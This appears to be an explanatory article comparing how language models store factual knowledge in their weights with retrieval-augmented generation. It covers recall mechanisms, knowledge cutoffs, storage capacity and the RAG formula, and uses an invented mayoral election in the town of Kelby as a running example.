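# World knowledge in language models: training it in or retrieving it at prompt time

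## Two ways a language model can come by a fact

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone asks it a factual question, the answer can come from two places. Training may have stored the fact in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it computes with. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. Or a search step may have found a document containing the fact and added it to the prompt along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of the world should be in the parameters. The disagreement is partly about cost, accuracy and predictability. Training mixes each new fact with everything else the model has learned, which could change its behaviour in ways nobody foresaw.

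### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "so long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The starting text is called the prompt. It contains the user's question, usually some standing instructions from the developer, and any added documents.

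The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, describes this step as a lookup in a table that is learned during training along with the rest of the model. A series of layers then processes the embeddings, each computing new lists from the previous layer's output, which *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) writes as h<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>i−1</sub>). These lists are called hidden states, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position. Within each layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions. Press points out that no other part of the network combines information from different tokens, so a document in the prompt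 can influence the answer only through attention.

The weights are the numbers that define these computations. (Parameters also include a few other trained numbers, but most people use the two words interchangeably.) Press estimates the number of weights in the layers as twelve times the number of layers times the square of the embedding length. A small model with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers has about 6.4 billion by this rule, or 6.7 billion including the tables at both ends. The embedding table for its 32,000 tokens has only 131 million, or 2 percent of the total. Most of the numbers that training adjusts are in the layers, and their effects appear in the hidden states, so it is often imprecise to say that knowledge is "in the embeddings."

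Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. An algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. To complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" correctly, a model needs to have stored Virginia Woolf's name in its weights. Jurafsky and Martin use this example to show how a model acquires world knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. The same process can also teach a model that professors are men, as in their next example, where "he" follows "The professor said that".

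Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as instructions paired with good responses. This changes the weights again. Once people start using the model, the weights normally stay fixed.

### One new mayor, two routes

Suppose the invented town of Kelby elects Marta Dunn to replace Paul Hollis as mayor, and a developer wants an existing model to name the new mayor correctly.

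The developer can collect articles about the election and continue training the model on them. At first, after "The mayor of Kelby is", the model gives Hollis most of the probability and Dunn almost none. The training algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would make Dunn more likely, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the model produces Dunn unaided, in any conversation. But nothing in the procedure confines the change to Kelby, because the same weights also affect answers about other towns, other people called Dunn, and unrelated subjects such as tax law and bread. Most of those answers may shift too little for anyone to notice, but some may shift more.

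The other way is to leave the weights unchanged and supply the fact in the prompt. The developer adds a report of the election to a datastore, a collection of documents that a component called the retriever searches when a question comes in. When someone asks who runs Kelby, the retriever finds the report and the system pastes it into the prompt. Dunn is now a likely next token because her name appears earlier in the prompt. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, a prompt changes no weights, and the model keeps nothing from it after the conversation ends. If the next user's question fails to trigger the search, the model will answer Hollis again.

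Retrieval is also attractive because the model doesn't retain the fact. Its weights stay the same, so the same prompt about bread produces the same probabilities as it did last week. The report about Dunn can affect an answer only if the retriever fetches it. The drawback is that the system has to find the fact again each time, and the model has to use it when it is in the prompt.

### Knowledge cutoffs

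A language model's weights don't change after training, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists April 30, 2026 as that model's cutoff. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. If Kelby holds its election in late November 2026, all of these models will need retrieval to name the winner.

A model's published cutoff is a rough guide to what it knows about events near that date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models without outside help on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Most models' accuracy is steady for the earlier months, then declines and levels off. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy levels off in June 2026, which suggests that it has some knowledge from after its official cutoff. Claude Haiku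 5.5's accuracy starts to decline in October 2025 and levels off in June 2026, its official cutoff, so its knowledge of financial news weakens over the eight months before that date. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, has two official dates, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data as a whole. Its accuracy matches the first date, falling from 37.0 percent in January 2025 to 27.2 percent in February, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. These figures cover only finance, and Li and colleagues found different dates for different kinds of financial fact within a single model.

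Asking a model for its cutoff date is less reliable than using the developer's date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three dates for each model: the developer's, the model's own answer, and an estimate from test questions. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer gave August 2023 and the model answered 2021. Its results on the test questions showed breaks in April and August 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and treats the release date as the only strict upper limit.

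A model with a training cutoff well after the election may still name Hollis, because years of articles that name Hollis remain in the training text. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 real successions among heads of state, chief executives, head coaches and others, in four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the cases where a question about a stated date showed that the new name was in the weights. When the question had no date, the models still favoured the predecessor in 4 to 10 percent of these cases, depending on the model. Adding a one-line prefix with a date corrected 61 to 81 percent of these errors, without changing the weights or putting a document in the prompt.

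The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts, which made nearly every address in the country out of date. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned of the reform. Fourteen of those 20 still named only the new province in at most 11 percent of answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding only a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100 percent. The position of the date also mattered. When today's date was in the developer's instructions instead of the question and step-by-step reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in at least 68 percent of answers.

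Retrieval has a similar problem, because a datastore can hold last year's article next to this year's. When Phan and Nguyen put an old and a new passage into the prompt together, small models that had never learned of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time. Five models that knew of it did so at most 5 percent of the time. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so their knowledge may not explain the gap. Still, the gap is a hint that what a model learned in training may affect how well it reads its prompt.

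### World knowledge, world models and what "blending" means

The fact that Marta Dunn is mayor of Kelby is a piece of world knowledge. A world model is a broader internal representation of how things are and how they relate, which a system can use to make predictions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it. A model that has only stored the sentence about Dunn might need a separate article to learn that Hollis no longer chairs the council, while one with a working representation of local government would not.

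A language model that has learned many facts can appear to have a world model even if it doesn't. The Quanta article describes an experiment in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1 percent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, which a consistent internal map should have prevented. Quanta concludes that today's systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics", loose rules of thumb that need not agree with one another. One navigation experiment can't establish that for every model, but it is enough reason to distinguish world knowledge from a world model. Most experiments on adding knowledge to models add facts, which may or may not give the model a coherent picture of the world.

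People who speak of blending a world model into a language model's embeddings can mean any of three things.

The most common way is ordinary training, as in the first route for Kelby. Training spreads the facts across weights that the model also uses for everything else, and this changes the hidden states. Finding where the weights store the fact about the mayor takes a separate investigation.

The second starts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by named relations, such as "Kelby, has mayor, Marta Dunn". A separate procedure turns each entity into a vector (a list of numbers, like an embedding) that reflects its relations to the others. The language model then mixes the vector for Kelby into its hidden state wherever the town's name occurs in the text. The fact is still stored in an identifiable place outside the layers, but the layers have to learn to use it.

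In the third, designers build a large lookup table into the model and let training fill it. Only the entries that match the current text take part in a prediction. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such tables as explicit memory, a distinct storage component with its own rules of access, and gives the system Engram as an example. It also classes Engram's memory as offline, because training writes the entries, which then stay fixed while the model answers.

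The worry about unpredictability bears hardest on ordinary training, because there a new fact has no compartment of its own.

### The worry in a form that evidence can decide

The worry about mixing things together is hard to confirm or refute when stated so generally. It can be tested as two claims: that adding a fact changes the model's answers to unrelated prompts, and that nobody could have predicted the change from the data. The worry is justified only if both are true. If unrelated answers don't change, there is no damage, and if they change predictably, a developer can check for the damage or leave the data out.

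The first part requires comparing the same model before and after training, and deciding carefully which questions count as unrelated to the new text. The model's answer about who chairs Kelby's council should change, but its answer about the mayor of the next town should not. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, took a key word from the new text and measured its probability following openings with no logical connection to that text. They then divided the probability after training by the probability before. A ratio well above one means that the word has leaked into unrelated contexts. Because this measure tracks a single word, it can miss leaks that take other forms. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of changes by comparing the outputs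 of two versions of a model and describing the differences in words, for instance that one contradicts itself more often or drifts to unrelated topics such as K-pop.

For the second part, it matters what the forecaster can see. A judge in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) sees only the training data. It lists the changes in behaviour that the data will probably cause, including on unrelated prompts, each specific enough to test. Sun and colleagues used both the data and the model before training, and found that the key word's probability before training predicts how far it will leak afterwards. So someone who has run the articles about Kelby through the old model may foresee a side effect that would surprise someone who has only read them. Developers always have the old model, so it is fairer to judge them by what the first person could foresee.

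Both might miss some side effects. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents links two behaviours, but the link appears only when later fine-tuning on one behaviour also produces the other. Comparing the model before and immediately after training on the documents would not reveal the problem.

### Four places to keep the facts

Proposals for where world knowledge should live fall into four positions, which engineers can and do combine.

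The first way is to train facts into the weights, so that the model has Dunn's name available in every conversation and can connect it with whatever else it has learned.

The second way is to keep facts in documents and retrieve them at prompt time, so correcting the name of Kelby's mayor means replacing an article.

On the third view, the problem starts in pretraining. The proposed solution is a limited memory language model, which learns from the start to look up facts such as Dunn's election in an external store instead of memorising them.

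The fourth keeps the facts inside the model but stores them separately, in large tables of trained embeddings called conditional memory. The model reads only the entries that match its input text.

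## The case for learning facts during training

A fact in the weights is available whenever the model needs it. A model that learned about Marta Dunn in training can mention her halfway through a letter to Kelby's council without stopping to look her up. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay from searching at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds for each claim a system checks, and a long answer can contain dozens of claims. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that search tools have not made parametric knowledge secondary, because models need it for fluency, speed and "integration across contexts".

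Integration means using several facts together. Suppose someone asks whether the mayor of Kelby is likely to back a new cycle path. A useful answer draws on who the mayor is, what she campaigned on, what powers a mayor has and what cycle paths cost. A model with all of this in its weights can combine it as it writes, while a retrieval system has to fetch each piece. But combining stored facts in one go can require a larger model. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" They proved that a model needs either layers large enough to hold every fact or embeddings whose length grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless it writes down the intermediate names before answering.

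A model also needs a good deal of knowledge to work out what to search for. If a patient lists symptoms without naming the disease, a model that hasn't learned about the disease can't put its name in a query. Searching for the symptoms may still work, but Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that results are sensitive to how the system words the query. The tests on Vietnamese addresses suggested that background knowledge could also help the model interpret the results. These points support training a broad stock of knowledge into the weights, but they don't establish how broad it should be.

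### How a model stores and recalls a fact

In each layer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and processes each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The hidden state x at position i after layer ℓ is therefore

x<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> = x<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ−1</sup> + a<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> + m<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>

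where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP.

Many researchers think of the MLP as a lookup table. One set of weights compares the hidden state with many patterns, and a second set adds particular numbers to the hidden state for each pattern that matches. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the hidden state at the token "Jordan" matches a pattern, and the MLP adds the features "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". On this account, learning a fact means adjusting the weights until the MLP adds the correct features when the relevant pattern matches.

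*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), recall facts. For each model, it uses about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information to the hidden state at the last token of the name, until it encodes many things about the company.
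2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position draws the matching attribute out of the enriched hidden state, and "Apple" becomes the likely next token.

Geva and colleagues tested these steps by blocking attention inside the model. When they blocked attention from the last position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words mattered in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent. They also translated the hidden state at the end of the name into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "quarterback" and "NFL". In the higher layers, close to half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.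 For the average of the name's starting embeddings, the share was only 4 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. So most of the information these two models held about a name came from their layers.

Researchers are fairly confident of this sequence, although Geva and colleagues saw the final extraction step in only about 70 percent of predictions, and both models are small and old. They are less sure where a fact is stored. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats successful fact-editing experiments as strong evidence that facts are stored in the MLPs. But *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports accurate edits in many layers and in the attention weights. If edits work almost anywhere, a successful edit is only weak evidence that the fact was already stored there. *SCAN* (2026) found the components behind individual facts concentrated in the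 shallow and middle-to-deep layers of two newer models, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B.

Attention seems to hold facts as well. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed all the MLPs from their models, which still stored about as much per parameter with enough training. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an answer as the sum of several contributions. Some attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) respond to the subject and others to the relation. A subject head can bring up an attribute that is irrelevant to the question.

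Ravfogel and colleagues offer a rival account, in which the embeddings store the facts. They trained one-layer models on random facts and found that each subject's embedding became roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes. The MLP only selected the requested attribute. To check this, they froze the MLP and gave the model new embeddings for an entirely new set of facts, which it recalled. Names in real models usually span several tokens, so the researchers suggest that a similar structure might form in the middle layers instead. None of these accounts assigns each fact its own small set of weights, which is one reason to expect that adding a fact could disturb others.

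### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li measured models' capacity for facts in bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely answers, and each further bit doubles the number of possible answers. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies and calculated how many bits the weights must contain to explain the models' accuracy. They found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

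The biographies give each person a gender, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer. There are 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 possible combinations, so specifying one takes 47.6 bits, or about 8 bits per fact. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines it. At the higher rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which is enough for 294 million people, or 1.8 billion facts.

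That figure applies when the training text contains only the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much useless text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. It fell by only a factor of 2 when they put a marker at the start of each useful passage, similar to a web address identifying a Wikipedia page.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | People in a 7-billion-parameter model | Facts |
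|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 294 million | 1.8 billion |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 147 million | 880 million |
| 100 exposures, with useless text | 0.05 | 7 million | 44 million |
| 100 exposures, with useless text and markers | 0.5 | 74 million | 440 million |

These numbers are rough because they extend results from much smaller models and leave out the space needed for the names themselves. Still, the top and third rows differ by a factor of forty for the same model, so training data can matter as much as size. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could store under ideal training.

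Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, because they measured the total information that the weights can absorb. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much more compactly the strings could be encoded using the model. Any saving must come from memorisation, including of fragments of strings that the model couldn't reproduce in full. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that the model had learned from English sentences and could use to answer questions, so their figure is better for estimating how many facts a model can hold.

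The constant also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with its own small models and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues required perfect recall of up to 49,920 random facts and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. They measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on all but their smallest datasets, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure despite a very different design.

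Basareh and colleagues also found that a smaller model could store the same number of facts when the facts were related. This was true when relations held in both directions, as with siblings, or when one fact followed from two others, as with grandmothers. The result supports the view that the weights can hold more than a list of separate facts. However, the saving appeared only after an extensive search for the best training settings. With the more limited tuning common in earlier work, related facts needed as large a model as random ones.

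### Repetition and wording

Each time a model trains on a fact, its weights change only slightly, and training on other text changes them again. A fact that appears only a handful of times may therefore never become the most likely answer. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that quality follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how often the topic appears in training text. At the low end of the curve, models invent plausible references that follow a template. Quality then climbs steadily and levels off. Larger models improve mainly on less common topics, because recall of common ones is already good. The curve explains about 60 percent of the variation among 16 models, so there are many exceptions.

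Varying the wording of a fact matters separately from repeating it. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, each person has a single biography that the model reads 1,000 times. In another, the sentences change at every reading, with 50 templates for each attribute. Models stored roughly 2 bits per parameter in both cases. But Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier finding that when each person has only one fixed biography, a model can learn the text word for word and still answer almost no questions about it.

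A likely reason is that the model has learned to recall the fact from the wrong cue. If "Princeton" always follows the same sentence, the model can predict it from that sentence without connecting it to the person's name. A question contains the name but not the sentence, so the recall process described by Geva and colleagues can't retrieve the fact. Changing the wording leaves the name as the only reliable cue. Varied text needn't use extra capacity, either. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, and the models trained on them stored nearly as many bits per parameter. Developers also vary the wording when they add facts to an existing model.

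### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A wrong answer can mean that the fact is missing from the model's weights or that the model failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tried to tell these apart for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using 13 models from Google and OpenAI. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then either asked it to continue or added a question. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction the article states the fact and two in reverse.

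GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. By contrast, Gemma3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had failed to encode 23 percent. In larger Gemma3 models, a larger share of the errors came from failed recall.

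The definitions widen this gap somewhat. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, with a long passage to help, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four question tests. A looser standard for knowing would make recall look better, but it wouldn't explain why recall was so much worse for some facts than for others. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6 percent from the most-viewed fifth and only 63.3 percent from the least-viewed fifth.

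A model may also learn a fact in only one direction. It may say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and it follows from training models to predict the next token. Training on the sentence "Marta Dunn is the mayor of Kelby" gives the model practice in predicting Kelby after Dunn, but not Dunn after Kelby. Unless other articles mention the town first, the model may have little to recall when asked who the mayor of Kelby is.

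In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the same direction as the article stating the fact, and 74 percent when the direction was reversed. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse. That conclusion may be too strong, because a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, and the model could start from that answer and recall the link in the direction it learned.

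The language of a question can also keep a model from recalling a fact. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) took subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested and asked about them in other languages. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points. Accuracy rose by 15 points, with similar compute, when the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in.

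### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can help them recall facts even when the question requires no deduction, such as where a band first played. Calderon and colleagues found that it let reasoning-trained models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It produced correct answers for at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded, so most of the benefit seems to come from recalling facts already in the weights. It also cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

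Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for the improvement. One is the extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was still 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning. Very long stretches of filler did worse than moderate ones, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

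Reasoning also helps because it produces related facts that make the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning off and put the list in the prompt, minus the statement that gave away the answer, the model got it right again. Filler of the same length did not help. This may also explain the gain on reverse questions, because the reasoning often lists candidate answers, and the model can check each one in the direction it learned the fact.

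The method works better when the facts the model generates are correct. On the same set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was invented. Part of the gap exists because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

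Training can make reasoning models better at recalling facts they have already learned. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, rewarding correct final answers without grading the reasoning. Accuracy on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning instead raised accuracy to only 63.8 percent.

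It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better recall, because the model could also have learned new facts from the training questions or become better at TriviaQA's style. Accuracy rose by less on question collections that Ma and Hewitt hadn't trained on: 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA, and a statistically insignificant 0.6 on the much harder SimpleQA. The trained model's reasoning didn't look noticeably better; often the model just reached the right answer sooner.

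### Rare facts and outdated facts

Critics of storing facts in the weights point out that most facts are rare. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models are poor at memorising facts that seldom appear in training, and concluded that models need outside sources such as retrieval. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites the earlier paper's estimate that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

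Li's own results strengthen the objection. He put 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. But newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. A model can't work out the year an obscure club began, so it has to store the date. Even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model couldn't reliably identify the field and one work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

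One reply is that a developer can make room for more rare facts without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 experts, which used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time, and found that their capacity to store knowledge was at most 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. Li also found that the total number of parameters predicts knowledge better than the number used for each token.

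Calderon and colleagues reply that the strongest models have already stored most rare facts and need better recall. This is convincing for the facts they tested, but those facts come from the less popular pages of Wikipedia, whose subjects are still better known than a little-cited computer scientist. Neither reply applies to facts that no training text contains, such as the contents of a company's private files.

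Outdated facts are a harder problem. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change, so their figure of 95 to 98 percent doesn't cover facts that do, such as who a city's mayor is. Defenders can answer that many of the facts people ask about, such as birth dates and chemistry, are stable. Some outdated answers are also recall failures, and Hossain and colleagues corrected most of those they studied by adding a date to the question. But adding a date can't help with an election held after the training text ends.

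## The case for retrieving facts at prompt time

Supporters of retrieval point out that it can supply recent and private facts as soon as someone adds the documents to the datastore, without training on the private ones. Each passage comes from a known document, so the answer can cite it and a reader can check it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) contrasts retrieval with knowledge in the weights, which is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source.

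Retrieval can also limit each user to the documents they are allowed to see. Suppose a councillor and a resident of Kelby both ask about the sale of the town hall. The retriever can search the confidential minutes for the councillor and skip them for the resident. If the developer had trained the minutes into the model, both people would be using the same weights, and the developer would have to train the model to withhold the minutes from the resident, with no guarantee that it would work.

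The best early evidence that replacing documents can update a system comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They built two datastores from Wikipedia, one from December 2016 and one from December 2018, and asked the model who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands in between. The model named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 datastore and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 one. When the dates didn't match, it scored 4 and 12 percent. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference in scores came from the documents. But about three in ten answers were wrong even with the right datastore.

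### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system splits the documents into passages, usually called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The system then builds either a keyword index, which lists the chunks that contain each word, or an embedding index, which stores one embedding per chunk, computed by a neural network called an encoder.

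When a question arrives, keyword search looks for chunks that contain its words. The standard method, BM25, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for chunk length. Embedding search runs the question through an encoder too, then finds the chunks whose embeddings have the largest inner product with the question's (the two lists multiplied number by number, then summed). This can match "Who runs Kelby?" to "Dunn took office as the town's mayor", even though they share no words.

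Embedding search works better on some tasks and keyword search on others. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding search with BM25, a keyword search, accuracy on a collection of real search questions fell from 44.0 to 31.8 percent. On a fact-checking task full of proper names, BM25 did slightly better, with 75.1 percent against 74.5. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that compressing a passage into one embedding tends to lose identifiers and rare technical terms, so keywords work better for finding a part number. Many systems run both searches and merge the results, which engineers call hybrid search.

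A reranker then reorders the shortlist. It reads the question and each chunk together, whereas an encoder has to summarise each chunk before the question is known. This makes the reranker more accurate, but far too slow to run on millions of chunks. The system then pastes the best few chunks into the prompt, often with their titles and an instruction to cite them, and the model writes its answer.

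### The formula behind RAG

The idea of treating retrieval as part of the model's prediction goes back to *REALM* (2020), which divides the task into two steps: retrieve a document, then predict the output from the input and the document. REALM does this during pretraining, where the input is a sentence with some words hidden and the output is the missing words. Later the same year, Lewis and colleagues applied the two steps to a generator and a retriever that had each already been through pretraining, and called the result retrieval-augmented generation. Their main formula is

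p(y | x) ≈ Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y is an answer and z runs over the passages that the retriever ranks highest. The first factor is the chance that the retriever gives to a passage, and the second is the chance that the model gives to the answer when it reads the question with that passage. Multiplying them and adding up over the passages gives the answer's overall probability.

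Suppose someone asks who the mayor of Kelby is, and the retriever returns three passages. The system turns the passages' scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

| Passage | Score | Chance of the passage | Chance of "Dunn" given the passage | Chance of "Hollis" given the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the election | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
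| Old profile of Hollis | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Guide to Kelby's market | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The probability of "Dunn" is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.575, and the same calculation gives 0.35 for "Hollis". The market guide doesn't mention the mayor, so with that document the model relies on its weights, which favour Hollis. If the retriever had swapped the scores of the report and the old profile, the probability of "Hollis" would be 0.605 and that of "Dunn" 0.32, without any change to the model.

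The formula also allows the retriever to learn from questions and answers alone. If the election report makes the correct answer likely, giving the report a higher chance makes the answer more likely too, so training moves the question's embedding towards the report's. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together but left the passage embeddings fixed so that they didn't have to rebuild the index. Accuracy on the search questions was 41.2 percent with a frozen retriever and 44.0 percent with a trained one. The gain is modest partly because the retriever had already learned from labelled passages.

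In this version, called RAG-Sequence, a single passage has to account for the whole answer. The alternative, RAG-Token, takes the weighted average again at every token, so one answer can draw on several passages. Suppose one passage names Kelby's mayor and another names the deputy, and the retriever gives each passage a probability of 0.5. Treat each name as one token, with a probability of 0.9 from the passage that contains it and 0.1 from the other. RAG-Sequence gives the correct pair of names a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token averages first, which gives 0.5 for each name and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the pair.

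Lewis and colleagues saw their model combine retrieved text with knowledge stored in its weights when it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. One retrieved passage had the most influence as the model began the title "A Farewell to Arms", and another as it began "The Sun Also Rises". After the first token of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others, because the model, once prompted by the retrieved text, could finish the title from its weights.

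Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt and rely on attention to weigh them, so the formula describes these systems only loosely. Many also use an off-the-shelf language model with no joint training.

### From one search to many

A single search often fails when the question lacks the words needed to find the answer. To learn where the mayor of Kelby went to school, a system must first find out that the mayor is Marta Dunn and then search for Dunn, whose biography may never mention Kelby. Early systems ran one search for every question, whether or not it helped. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes an intermediate stage, in which models generate special tokens that mark whether retrieval would be useful and how good their drafts are.

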